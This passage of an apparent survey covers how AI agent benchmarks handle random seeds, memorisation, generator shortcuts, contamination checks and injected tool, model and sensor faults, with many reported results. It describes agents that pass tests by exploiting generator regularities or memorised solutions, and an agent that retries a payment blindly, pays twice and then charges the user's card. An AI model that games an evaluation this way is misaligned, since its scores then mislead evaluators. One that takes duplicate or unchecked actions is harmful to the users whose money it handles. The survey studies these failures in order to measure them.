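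### Why difficulty drifts

Two valid configurations of the same task can differ in difficulty. In AndroidWorld's expense-tracking app, the agent has to choose a category from a bar that scrolls sideways. "Housing" and "Social" are visible without scrolling, while "Food" and "Other" are off-screen. Rawles and colleagues' agent, which ran on GPT-4 Turbo, could select the visible categories but consistently failed on the hidden ones because it never discovered that the bar scrolled. The random seed determines the category, and therefore whether the task tests scrolling.

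The same agent scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% on the whole benchmark with three different seeds. These differences could be due to chance alone. If each of the 116 tasks were an independent draw with a 29% chance of success, the total score would have a standard deviation of about four percentage points between runs, which is roughly the spread of these three scores.

In a second, more convincing experiment, Rawles and colleagues ran each of five tasks 20 times with one seed and 20 times with varying seeds. The agent failed at adding an expense and at editing a note with the single seed but succeeded fairly often with varying seeds, and both differences were statistically significant. An evaluator who used only that single seed would have concluded that the agent could not do these two tasks. The benchmark's main results in 2024 also used a single seed.

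In DigiWorld, success seems to depend much more on the scenario than on its configuration. D'Oro and colleagues estimate that success rates have a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points between scenarios in the same app, and about 5 between configurations of the same scenario. The second estimate is uncertain because each configuration had only three attempts. They expected chance alone to produce a spread of 28 points, and they observed 19. Data this noisy can't rule out a minority of configurations that are much harder than the rest, like the hidden expense categories.

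Difficulty varies even more when a generator invents whole worlds. In AgentOdyssey, GPT-5 with its full history in view completed all 17 main quest stages in the game Mark, but only 3 of 24 in Remnant and 2 of 21 in Robot Kingdom. Luck probably doesn't explain the gap, since another GPT-5 agent completed exactly one stage of Remnant in each of three runs. Part of the reason may be that each main stage opens only after the one before it is completed, so a single hard stage near the beginning blocks all the later ones, even if they are easy.

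### Keeping difficulty under control

The simplest way to control difficulty is through a setting on the generator. MIRAGE-World can enlarge the map, add obstacles or deepen the dungeon. AgentOdyssey gives every area, object and character a level, and makes strong enemies and valuable objects more likely in high-level areas, so a game becomes harder as the player advances. GENSTRAT has a complexity setting between 0 and 1 that determines how often unusual features appear. Such settings change the average difficulty but do not guarantee that any particular game is hard, because a large map can have a short route through it.

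Shadarevian and colleagues therefore also measure each game after generating it. One of their five measures, temporal contingency, is how much the best move now depends on what happens later in the deal. They estimate it by having simple programs play the game many times, without using any language model's results. In a tournament of twelve models between April and September 2026, the models' results differed more in games with higher temporal contingency. The gap between the best and worst models was 1.8 chips per game in the lowest third of games on this measure and 5.0 in the highest third.

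Some of that growth may come from higher stakes. On the eight games that a combined score ranked as hardest, the gap was 1.7 times the gap across all 50 games, but adjusting for payoff size reduced this to 1.35 times. Evaluators can still use such difficulty measures to give each test the same mix of easy and hard games.

Designers can make the remaining luck affect every agent equally. In GENSTRAT, two models play each deal twice, swapping seats in between, so neither benefits from better cards. A phone benchmark can do something similar by giving every agent the same list of seeds. One agent may still find the hidden expense category harder than another does, but that is a difference between the agents, which the test is supposed to measure.

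## How much variation defeats memorisation?

DigiWorld has 3.2 million configurations across 387 scenarios, an average of more than 8,000 per scenario. If each configuration needed a different series of taps, a script with one recording per scenario would succeed about once in 8,000 attempts. D'Oro and colleagues' replay agent scored 6.9%, more than 500 times that rate, so in some scenarios thousands of configurations must share the same solution.

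### Counting the variants that matter

Suppose a task has K equally likely variants, each needing a different sequence of actions, and an agent has stored the right sequence for m of them. If it can tell at the start which variant it faces, it succeeds with probability m/K. A blind script can't tell, so it has to pick one of its m stored sequences. The chance that it has the right sequence and picks it is m/K × 1/m = 1/K, so storing more sequences doesn't help.

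A feature increases K only if it changes what the agent has to do. The courier's building might have three possible doors, ten wall colours and ten carpets. That makes 300 configurations, but the robot needs only three routes, so K = 3. A logout button that never moves has K = 1, whatever surrounds it. Moving the button may not increase K either, if the move is so small that the old tap still lands on it.

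A blind script with a recording for every task has an expected score equal to the average of 1/K across the benchmark's tasks, and a few tasks with K = 1 can account for most of that average. If 27 of DigiWorld's 387 scenarios had K = 1 and replay never worked on the others, the script would score 7.0%. The real values of K are surely more varied than in this example.

Some older tests unintentionally had a low K. *UniMASK* (2022) reports that a small network could earn fairly good scores on standard simulated control tasks by memorising a single recorded run. The paper switched to a maze with a random start and goal, where memorising one run led to extremely poor performance.

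An evaluator can estimate K without studying the software, by running a replay agent while varying one feature at a time. If the recording always works when only the theme changes, but works one time in five when only the data changes, then changing the theme does nothing to stop replay, and K for the data is about 5. D'Oro and colleagues changed several features together in their replay test, so we can't tell from the 6.9% which of them broke the scripts.

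A large K also offers less protection if the agent can practise on the same generator. After n random training episodes, the agent has met an expected share of the variants equal to

1 − (1 − 1/K)^n

With K = 1,000, this is 63% after 1,000 episodes and 95% after 3,000. Game-playing agents routinely train for far longer than that.

### How many training levels were enough?

From 2018, several groups measured how many levels it takes to stop an agent from memorising them. They trained neural networks by trial and error on a fixed set of generated levels, then tested them on new levels from the same generator. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) used mazes. Its agents could memorise specific mazes, and sticky actions and random starts often failed to prevent this, as Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues note in *Quantifying Generalization in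 Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

The Brute collapses under sticky actions, probably because it needs an exact match with its history, while a neural network can recognise a familiar maze from the screen and resume the stored route.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues ran their own experiments on CoinRun, a game they designed for the purpose. The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. They trained a small network and a deeper one on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply. The table gives the percentage of levels solved after 256 million steps:

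| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The number of levels needed to defeat memorisation depends on both the game and the learner. With 100 levels, both networks had a gap of about 33 points between old and new levels. The deeper network needed 4,000 levels to bring the gap below two points, and the small one needed 16,000. In a maze game where the agent saw only its immediate surroundings, the gap was still nearly 12 points with 16,000 mazes and fell below one point only with 64,000.

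The results on new levels also show that these agents were not just replaying memorised routes. By the m/K argument, an agent that had only memorised 100 complete routes would solve almost no new levels, yet agents trained on only 100 levels solved two-thirds of them. They had learned something that transferred, even if it was little more than running right and jumping.

At the other extreme, the agents with an unlimited supply of levels encountered about two million of the 2^32 possible ones, or 0.05%, so stored solutions to whole levels cannot explain their success. Stored fragments, such as when to jump at a common obstacle, might explain it. It is hard to distinguish a collection of such fragments from a skill.

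Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the experiment to Procgen, a set of 16 games with procedurally generated levels. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In a second experiment, the researchers presented the levels in a fixed order and ended the episode at the first failure. Agents became competent at the first several levels of most games but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers randomised the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

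In other experiments, agents trained on few levels did very badly on new ones. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), agents trained on one level of a Zelda-like game scored close to the maximum on that level, but often did worse on other levels than an agent that acted at random. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023), an agent that could see only its own position in a maze trained on 128 mazes and memorised its routes through them. On new mazes, it did no better than before training.

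More recent work has tested language-model agents in entirely different environments from those they were trained in. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, in one of four text environments at a time and tested it in the other three. The environments were an online shop, a box-pushing puzzle, a simulated household and a simulated laboratory. In preliminary experiments, scores rose in the training environment but fell in the unseen ones.

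Resemblance to the test environment was not the main factor in how well training carried over. Training on the box-pushing puzzle prepared the model for the laboratory better than training on the household did, although household and laboratory tasks are much alike. Liu and colleagues also found that adding irrelevant details to the observations during training consistently improved results in unseen environments. These details would not stop a replay agent in a test, though, because they add nothing to K.

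### What changes do to current agents

D'Oro and colleagues also measured how much each of DigiWorld's axes matters to agents that watch the screen. They compared pairs of configurations that differed on one axis only and averaged the size of the difference in success rate, regardless of its direction. For Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026, the averages over the 15 apps were:

- 18.6 percentage points for the task parameters
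- 17.1 for the data profile
- 16.1 for the theme
- 14.4 for the starting screen

D'Oro and colleagues infer that no single axis dominates and that a benchmark should vary several. Sixteen points is a surprisingly large effect for colours, fonts and spacing, but chance accounts for some of it. If an agent has a 50% chance of success, two sets of 20 attempts will differ by about 13 points on average even when nothing has changed. This difference is larger for smaller sets and smaller for tasks that the agent nearly always or nearly never solves. The measure doesn't subtract this noise, so the list is weak evidence about which axis matters most or how much any of them matters.

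It also does not rank the axes of variation by how well they defeat replay. A theme that moves every button would break a memorised script, but an agent that finds buttons by looking for them might do as well as before.

Few computer-use benchmarks allow even this comparison. D'Oro and colleagues reviewed ten earlier benchmarks and credited only OpenApps (Ullrich et al., 2025) with systematically varying at least two features of the environment. Its apps are purpose-built and can change in appearance. But OpenApps doesn't automatically check that each configuration works, so an agent could fail on a changed version because the app is broken.

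In robotics, LIBERO-PRO changes the tasks of an earlier benchmark, LIBERO. One kind of change moves the objects and the furniture they sit on, and another rewrites the instruction and what counts as success. *Encore* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the robot models OpenVLA and π0 scored zero.

Later systems do far better. Kang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 study three human demonstrations and write a program to control the robot. The demonstrations showed only the original tasks, so the model had to transfer what it saw to test episodes with moved objects or new instructions. Its programs succeeded in 96.3% of 3,000 such episodes. The best earlier system of this kind, ASPIRE, scored 89.3% with the same model.

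However, each agent could test and rewrite its program on 15 starting states from the changed task before the final evaluation, so the first versions give a better idea of how much carried over directly. When the objects had moved, the first versions succeeded in 29% of practice episodes on average, and the final versions succeeded in 97% of test episodes. Without demonstrations, no first version succeeded, but the final versions still reached 96%. Most of the success on moved objects therefore came from working out the new layout through practice, which is a form of adaptation but differs from coping with a new layout on the first attempt.

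### When an agent reuses coordinates

In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) examined how much of an agent's success came from stored information. GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated two-armed robot on 26 tasks, using camera images and the robot's own position readings. After each of up to 15 training episodes per task, it rewrote a file of notes, which could include coordinates. The researchers then froze the notes and ran 510 test episodes. The success rate was 81.7%, compared with 46.7% for the same model without such notes.

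Seven of the tasks keep the same layout throughout, although the objects, backgrounds and instructions vary. The other 19 also vary the layout. Yao and colleagues counted how many of the robot's arm movements were aimed within one centimetre of a coordinate in the notes. As a baseline, they made the same count for runs by the model without notes:

| Successful episodes | Median share of movements near a stored coordinate | Baseline without notes |
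|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a single layout | 76% | 3% |
| Varied tasks, layout met in training | 22% | 0% |
| Varied tasks, new layout | 11% | 0% |

The stored coordinates remained useful when the backgrounds and instructions changed, but most became useless when the layout changed, as the m/K argument predicts. The agent still received camera images and had instructions to treat the notes as hypotheses to verify, so it was not blindly following a script.

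On the four tasks that require the most precision, such as putting a peg in a hole, the notes raised success from 11.3% to 82.5%. But each of these tasks has only one layout, and the average share of movements close to stored coordinates ranged from 69% to 89% across the four. It is unclear how much of the gain would remain if the objects started in different positions.

The notes also helped on new layouts, where coordinates could not. On the 15 varied tasks that had both kinds of layout, the agent with notes succeeded in 83.1% of episodes with familiar layouts and 87.5% with new ones. The model without notes scored 73.8% and 63.1%. It had not practised on either group, so its lower score on the new layouts suggests they were probably harder. The notes added about 24 points on those layouts. One useful note was a general lesson to lift an object by a centimetre to test the grip before carrying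 it away.

Stored coordinates can also mislead. In 41 of the 93 failed episodes, at least a quarter of the movements were close to a coordinate in the notes. When tightening a nut, the robot relied heavily on stored coordinates in all six failures as well as in the 14 successes. The notes for that task contained positions from successful attempts that were only a few millimetres from positions in stalled ones.

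### Can an agent learn the generator?

More levels make it harder to memorise each one, but they also give an agent more opportunity to learn whatever the levels have in common. Some of what it learns is the skill the evaluator wants to test, and some reflects accidents of the program that built the levels. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent can collect it by recognising coins and going to them, or by ignoring coins and always heading right.

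Solvability checks can create new regularities. Because DigiWorld leaves out accounts that cannot cover the requested transfer, an agent never needs to check the balance before sending money. An agent trained on these tasks could learn to skip the balance check without lowering its test score. This habit would eventually cause problems in a real banking app, where the balance may be too low.

Agents seem to learn patterns specific to particular generators. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues describe an experiment by Justesen and colleagues in which agents trained on generated levels and then played levels designed by people. Their performance depended strongly on which generator had produced the training levels. The results of Liu and colleagues are also compatible with this, although a model that gets worse in other environments may simply have forgotten earlier skills.

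The risk is greatest when developers train on the same generator that evaluators use. A public generator supplies unlimited practice tasks, so an agent can learn its regularities without having seen any of the test tasks. Whether this matters depends on what the score is for. For example, if the courier will be used only in buildings where the correct door always has the brighter lamp, following the lamp is a good strategy.

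### Comparing public seeds with fresh ones

Evaluators can use the seeds themselves to check whether a model has memorised published tasks:

1. They draw two sets of seeds at random, using the same version and settings of the generator. They publish one set with its tasks and keep the other secret.
2. They run a model that finished training before publication on both sets. Its scores should be equal apart from chance, which confirms that the two sets are about equally hard.
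3. They run later models on both sets. A higher score on the public set suggests that the model or its developers have met those tasks.

Suppose a model solves a share p of tasks it has never seen, and has memorised working solutions to a share c of the public tasks, regardless of how hard they are. Its expected score is p on the fresh set and c + (1 − c)p on the public set, so the expected gap is c(1 − p).

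If the model has memorised 20% of the public tasks and would solve 60% without help, the gap is 0.2 × 0.4 = 8 points. With independent tasks and the usual 5% significance level, evaluators would need about 560 tasks in each set for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the model would solve 90% anyway, the same amount of memorisation produces a gap of only 2 points, and they would need about 3,200. A small test that finds no gap is therefore poor evidence that a strong model has memorised nothing. (Whether evaluators should publish seeds at all is a separate question, which also involves reproducibility.)

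Even a very large test of this kind would miss a shortcut that works across the generator's whole range of tasks. Suppose the shortcut solves a share q of the tasks the generator can produce. The public and fresh sets are both random samples of those tasks, so the expected score is q on both and the expected gap is zero, even if q = 1. A courier that steers towards the brighter lamp gets full marks on both sets. In CoinRun, the gap between old and new levels vanished when agents had unlimited training levels. This rules out memorisation of individual levels, but it doesn't show whether an agent looks for coins or just runs to the right.

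### Holding back an axis or a rule

Evaluators can expose a generator-wide shortcut only by changing something the generator has kept the same. The mildest change is to hold back some values of a feature for the test. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues mention a benchmark by Packer and colleagues that uses different ranges for training and testing in six classic control tasks. Evaluators can also hold back all variation in a feature, for example by keeping the layout fixed in training and varying it only in the test. Or they can change a rule, by putting the coin in the middle of the level or hanging the brighter lamp over a wrong door.

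A high score on changed tasks is weaker evidence of adaptation if the agent has already practised with that kind of change. On 12 robot tasks in a benchmark called RoboDojo, Yao and colleagues' agent scored 52% both in standard scenes and in scenes with random backgrounds, lighting, objects and clutter. Its adaptation gap, the success rate on original tasks minus the success rate on changed versions, was therefore zero. VPP2, a robot model that does not use a language model in this way, fell from 46.4% to 12.6%. But Yao and colleagues' agent had written its notes after practising in both kinds of scene. The result shows that the agent handles this sort of variation well once it has met it, but not how it would respond if a feature of the task changed for the first time.

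Evaluators also have reason to choose the changes deliberately, even when the generator could make them at random. A random draw changes many things at once, so a failure has many possible causes. Rare conditions may also not come up. If one configuration in a hundred has a certain feature, 50 random episodes have a 61% chance of missing it. D'Oro and colleagues avoid the first problem by using matched pairs that hold everything else constant, although they still need enough attempts to distinguish a real difference from chance.

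In the courier example, this control distinguishes a robot that follows the brighter lamp from one that tries to read the door numbers but does it badly. If evaluators hang the lamp over one of the three doors at random, the two robots can look much alike, because the lamp-follower will succeed a third of the time. If they instead run 20 deliveries with the lamp over the right door and the same 20 with it over a wrong one, the lamp-follower drops from 20 successes to none, while the poor reader does about equally badly both times.

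## How are faults injected during a task?

Evaluators can change the environment before a task starts. They can also let the agent begin and then make something fail, such as a door, a camera or a payment service. Engineers call this fault injection. According to *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of AI agents that exchange messages, researchers don't wait for failures to happen because many are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to reproduce on a live system.

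### Six choices in a fault design

| Choice | Typical options |
|---|---|
| Component hit | A tool, the data it returns, the model behind the agent, a sensor, a motor |
| Error produced | An error code, no reply, a cut-off reply, a plausible but wrong answer |
| Trigger | A random draw at each call, a particular tool, a particular stage of the task |
| Duration | One call, a short burst, on and off, permanent |
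| Visibility | An error message, or nothing unusual |
| Recovery route | Trying again, correcting the request, using another tool, stopping and telling the user |

These choices have to be consistent with each other, because together they determine what a good agent should do. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) gives three examples. If a server is temporarily unavailable, the agent should repeat the call. If an edit fails because a required field is empty, the agent should fill in the field, since repeating the same edit would fail again. If a service requires an access token that the agent doesn't have, the agent should stop and tell the user.

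A trigger can be very narrow. The software in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) lets researchers delay only the message in which a planning agent hands its work to a coding agent. It records the delay in the same log as the normal run, so researchers can see what happened before and after it.

The recovery route needs the most care, because if a function disappears permanently and nothing can replace it, even a perfect agent cannot complete the task. Evaluators can avoid this by guaranteeing that another combination of functions still reaches the goal, so that an agent that stops at the missing function has overlooked an available route.

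### One payment, five outcomes

Suppose an agent has to pay Alex 200 dollars. The model writes a tool call with the recipient and the amount, and the agent's software sends it to the payment service. To inject a fault, the evaluator puts another program between the two. This program compares each call with a list of rules and either passes it on or interferes:

| Interference | What the program does | What the agent receives | Does Alex get the money? |
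|---|---|---|---|
| None | Passes on the call and the reply | "Paid" | Yes |
| Delay | Passes on the call but holds back the reply | A timeout | Yes |
| Block | Returns an error and drops the call | "Service unavailable" | No |
| Corruption | Passes on the call but alters the reply | A receipt for 20 dollars | Yes, 200 dollars |
| False acknowledgement | Returns a success message and drops the call | "Paid" | No |

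A false acknowledgement is identical to the response the agent would receive after a real payment, so the agent can detect the fault only by looking elsewhere, for example in the payment history. If the program also falsifies the history, no agent can detect the fault. Because the agent may not know the payment failed, the evaluator has to take the result from the payment service's own records, not from the agent's final message.

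The agent's code does not have to change, so the same program can test many agents. Iannillo (2025) described an early version called ChaosLLM. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes a newer version that offers permanent, temporary and intermittent faults, in proportions based on recorded incidents, and labels each altered reply as injected. The label helps researchers tell their own faults from real ones, but it would reveal the test if the model saw it.

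### Faults in the model's own replies

Evaluators can also inject faults when the agent software calls the language model, usually over the internet. AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* describes a 2026 tool that does this. It can replace the model's reply with a server error, a timeout or an empty message, cut it off at 30% of its length, garble its characters, or return it in the wrong format. It can inject these faults once, on every call, on 30% of calls at random, or on the first three calls only. Including some combined faults and some faults at set positions, the tool has 65 configurations.

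Faults like these mostly test the software around the model, since the model cannot control what happens to its reply. The damage varied widely between agent designs. MapCoder passes its work through a fixed series of stages. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, its pass@1 on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, fell by an average of 48.6 percentage points across the fault configurations. Three other designs lost between 18 and 24 points.

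AgentChaos concludes that the ranking of designs is the same whichever model they use, but its own HumanEval figures contradict this. EvoMAC lost the least of the four designs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but with GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Seed-1.8 it lost more than two of the others did. Only MapCoder had the same rank, last, with all four models.

Truncated replies did the most harm. A crash is easy to recognise, and the software can request the reply again, but half a program can look like a finished one, so the next stage carries on with it.

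### Should chance decide when a fault strikes?

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) injects faults at random points in a task. Its main experiments cover 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. A wrapper around the tools makes a random draw at every call, and at the medium setting it injects a fault into 17.5% of calls. A quarter of these faults are timeouts and a quarter are rate-limit errors, returned when there have been too many requests. The rest return data that is incomplete, out of date or in a changed format.

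Random triggers expose different tasks to different numbers of faults. The travel tasks took about five calls each. If the draws are independent, 38% of five-call episodes (0.825^5) contain no fault. The scheduling tasks took about two calls, which raises the share to 68%. An agent that makes unnecessary calls also encounters more faults, so its score partly reflects how many faults it encountered.

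Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both long superseded. A separate experiment injected one kind of fault at a time. Agents passed 79 of 80 episodes with timeouts, 78 of 80 with incomplete responses and 75 of 80 with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but a difference of four episodes could easily be chance. ReAct, an agent design that alternates reasoning and action, recovered from 38 of 47 visible faults, while Reflexion, which also reflects on its failures, recovered from 35 of 52. That difference could easily be chance too.

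Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, use a fixed trigger for faults instead. Their ToolMaze benchmark has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Each task is a network of tool calls, some of which need the results of others. For example, an agent might have to look up a share price, convert it to euros and email the result. A program lists every valid route through the network before a language model writes the user's request, so Zhu and colleagues know which routes remain after a fault.

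Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault. A fault is either visible, returning an error message, or silent, returning a wrong answer in the correct format. Either type can be temporary, affecting only the first call, or permanent.

ToolMaze attaches a fault to a group of interchangeable tools rather than to a single tool, so the agent cannot avoid it by happening to choose another. For example, if two weather services can do the same job, whichever one the agent calls first fails and the other then works. The agent therefore always has a way around the fault.

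A quarter of the tasks have no alternative tools. If the fault there is permanent, the correct response is to stop and report the problem. In the table, "warned" means that the agent's instructions mention possible tool failures and how to handle them:

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, temporary | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
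| Visible, permanent | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Silent, temporary | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Silent, permanent | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

Without faults and without a warning, Claude scored 77.0% and Gemini 71.3%. The adaptation gap for silent faults was therefore more than 60 points for both models.

The warning raised Claude's score with visible, temporary faults almost to its fault-free level, so Claude evidently could retry but often didn't without the warning. Part of the gain on permanent faults may come from a difference in the instructions. The standard instructions require the agent to complete every sub-task and never mention stopping, while the warning includes an explicit instruction to stop if a step is impossible. Without the warning, the agent may not have known what would count as success on tasks with no alternative.

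The way an error message reaches the model can affect the result. Woo and colleagues tested six open models with between 7 and 35 billion parameters. When a temporary error appeared in the tool's reply, as is usual, five of the six repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one never did. The researchers then put a description of the error and a sentence of advice into a new message in the user's role. On ToolMaze's visible faults, this raised success by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Because the message includes advice on what to do next, these gains measure how well the models follow that advice, not whether they could diagnose the fault themselves.

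### Wrong answers without an error message

A silent fault can test an agent only if the agent can notice it. ToolMaze's wrong answers contain flaws, such as a physical impossibility, a contradiction, a missing field or irrelevant content. For example, a negative number of items in stock is suspicious, but if a tool reports 40 items instead of 50, an agent with no other source has no reason to doubt it.

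*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) measured how often agents noticed injected faults. Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with a visible error and 58.8% of trials with silently corrupted data. They also reported one in 26.8% of matched control trials, where the task was the same but the tool worked correctly. The control is needed because an agent that distrusted every result would appear to detect every fault. Compared with this false-alarm rate, visible errors raised the rate of reported problems by about 65 percentage points, and corrupted data raised it by only 32.

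*AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar contrast with five agent set-ups, each tested ten times on every fault. On average across four faults in each category, they passed 9.2 of ten runs when a tool failed to execute and 4.8 when it returned bad data. Most of the models were small or old, including GPT-4.1 mini, but newer models have also struggled. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro and Qwen 3.7 Plus and Max on 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks with silent faults. The four models completed 10.9% of the tasks. They completed 28.1% when a monitor attached a note to the faulty result explaining what was wrong and which tools could help.

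Even when told about the fault, the agents failed more than two-thirds of the tasks, so noticing it was only part of the difficulty. These runs had extended reasoning switched off, and the same models might do better with it on.

### When the error message is wrong

In Gupta's wrapper, a call that times out never reaches the tool, so retrying is always safe. *RetryBench* (2026) distinguishes three things a real timeout can mean: the call failed before it did anything, it is still running, or it finished but its effect is not yet visible. A retry completes the task in the first case and creates a duplicate in the other two.

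In an example from *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), an agent has to pay 200 dollars to each of eight coworkers. The first payment, to Alex, goes through, but the service returns a server error. In one attempt, the agent checks its payment history, finds the payment and moves on to the other seven. In another, it pays Alex again without checking. The duplicate payment empties the account, and the agent pays the last coworker with the user's card.

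The error message is the same whether the payment went through or not:

| Agent's response | If the payment failed | If the payment went through |
|---|---|---|
| Retry at once | Alex gets 200 dollars | Alex gets 400 dollars |
| Stop and report | Alex gets nothing | Alex gets 200 dollars |
| Check, then decide | Alex gets 200 dollars, after a retry | Alex gets 200 dollars, with no retry |

If a share q of such errors hide a completed payment, retrying at once creates a duplicate with probability q, and stopping leaves the payment undone with probability 1 − q. If a test used only one kind of error, an agent could succeed every time by either always retrying or always stopping. Evaluators therefore need to mix both kinds, so that an agent can succeed reliably only by checking whether the payment went through.

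Checking can also mislead an agent if the records are out of date. One of the tools in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) has a search index that can lag by up to two minutes. In one condition, the researchers tell agents to allow for such delays before concluding that something does not exist, and to pass the matter to a person if they cannot confirm what happened.

Success checks can miss duplicate actions. In the coworker task, the benchmark's original check covers who received money and whether each payment was 200 dollars, so a second payment to Alex passes. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) also found duplicate actions in runs that ended in the correct state. When software made agents verify the outcome before retrying, duplicates fell in every setting tested, including an invoice task where success was already high. Evaluators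 who inject this kind of fault therefore have to count the agent's actions as well as check the final state.

The software around the model can prevent duplicates too. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested this in November with ten classes of fault, including crashes before and after an action and lost replies. Xu fed the same 96 prerecorded model responses to every version of the software. The full version records each action before sending it and attaches an identifier that lets the receiving system recognise a repeat. After a crash, it checks with the receiving system to find out what happened.

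In 200 cases where a crash or a repeated request could cause a duplicate, each of three simpler versions repeated the action 117 times, while the full version never did. Xu then switched off the question to the receiving system. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 cases where the crash came after the action, the software could not tell whether the action had happened. The full version's protection slowed it to about a seventh of the simplest version's speed.

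These tests show that an agent's score under uncertain errors depends partly on its software. For example, an agent that sends the same payment twice can still succeed if the payment service discards the repeat. The tests don't measure whether a model adapts, because the model responses were fixed.

### Faults in sensing and acting

A robot's sensors and motors can fail in similar ways. If x_t is the true reading at step t, the agent might instead receive one of the following:

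- A noisy reading, x_t + e_t, where e_t is a random error.
- A delayed reading, x_(t−d), which is d steps old.
- No reading at all.
- A frozen reading, x_s, which stays the same at every step after s.

Noise is often the mildest of these. If the courier stands still and the errors are independent, averaging 16 readings cuts the typical error to a quarter. Averaging doesn't help with a frozen reading. The courier can infer from a missing picture that its camera has failed, but a frozen picture looks like an empty, motionless corridor. It can detect the fault by moving and checking whether the picture changes. Delay matters more the faster the courier moves. At one metre per second, a picture half a second old shows a doorway half a metre from its current position relative to the courier.

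None of these faults affects a replay agent, so a sensor fault can make an agent that uses its sensors score below a script that ignores them. The fault is still informative when an evaluator compares the same agent's performance with and without it. If the courier delivers just as well with its camera covered, it was not relying on the camera.

Faults in the actions have the opposite effect, as when the Brute's scores fell sharply under sticky actions. A courier that checks its position after each movement can repeat any movement that failed.

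Looking again does not repair everything. *REAP* (2026) tested a system that plans how a robot should rearrange objects on a table. The researchers perturbed the plans in three ways: by giving the planner wrong information about which places were occupied, by making the gripper fail to pick things up, and by letting objects end up slightly away from where the plan put them. If the plan broke down, the robot could make a new one. The table gives the share of these replanned episodes that a single new plan rescued:

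| Perturbation | Episodes rescued |
|---|---|
| Wrong information about occupied places | 91–100% |
| Failed grasps | 85–100% |
| Objects 2 mm out of place | 55–60% |
| Objects 5 or 10 mm out of place | 7–19% |

A failed grasp usually has no effect on the robot's next attempt, but a misplaced object can stay misplaced, and new placements may drift too. The researchers attribute this limitation to the planner's simplified description of the table. Two search methods that differed by about eight points without perturbations got worse in much the same way when perturbations were added. A robot can therefore respond to a fault and still fail because its description of the world omits what went wrong.

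### Replaying a run, then moving it off course

Computer-use agents also have to deal with their own mistakes, such as a click that opens the wrong menu or a command that overwrites a file. To measure whether they can undo such mistakes, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, turn replay into a measuring instrument. Their method works on tasks from OSWorld and a similar Windows benchmark:

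1. An agent completes a task, and software records its actions.
2. The software replays these actions three times from the start. The researchers keep the recording only if all three replays succeed, so that later failures are unlikely to come from the computer behaving differently. About 64% of the candidates passed.
3. The software starts again and replays the run to a chosen step. A language model checks that the screen matches the original.
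4. The same kind of agent now receives instructions to go off course, usually for one step in the short test and up to five in the long one. The researchers keep the case only if the task's success check now fails.
5. The agent under test takes over, with a limited number of steps.
6. When it has finished, the software replays the rest of the original recording. The return counts as a success if the screen closely matches the chosen step and the replayed actions then complete the task.

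The final replay catches changes that a screenshot would miss. For example, if the wrong step altered a hidden settings file, the agent might close the window and make the screen look right, but the remaining actions could still fail because of the file. A run might also reach its goal from a visibly different screen, so Bang and colleagues require both checks. When the two checks disagreed, their combined result matched human judgement 81% of the time.

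When agents continued with the task, few ended up back at the chosen step. With at most two steps, the rate on OSWorld was 27.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 17.9% for GPT-5.4 and 0.9% for EvoCUA-32B, a model trained specifically to use computers. With at most ten steps, the rates for Claude and GPT-5.4 fell to 6.4% and 5.2%.

Agents did worse when given more time, which Bang and colleagues take as further evidence that agents struggle to recover. But the low rates show that agents rarely retrace their steps and stop there, which is narrower than failing to adapt. Nobody had asked these agents to return to an earlier screen. An agent that undid the mistake in two steps and spent the next eight continuing the task would no longer match the chosen step, so it would count as a failure. So would one that found another way to finish.

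When the researchers explicitly asked agents to restore the earlier state, the success rate rose by about 18 percentage points on average across the two benchmarks. The agents therefore had much of the ability but weren't using it, as with Claude's retries on ToolMaze. EvoCUA-32B improved much less, and Bang and colleagues suspect that training almost entirely on successful forward runs had weakened its ability to return to an earlier state.

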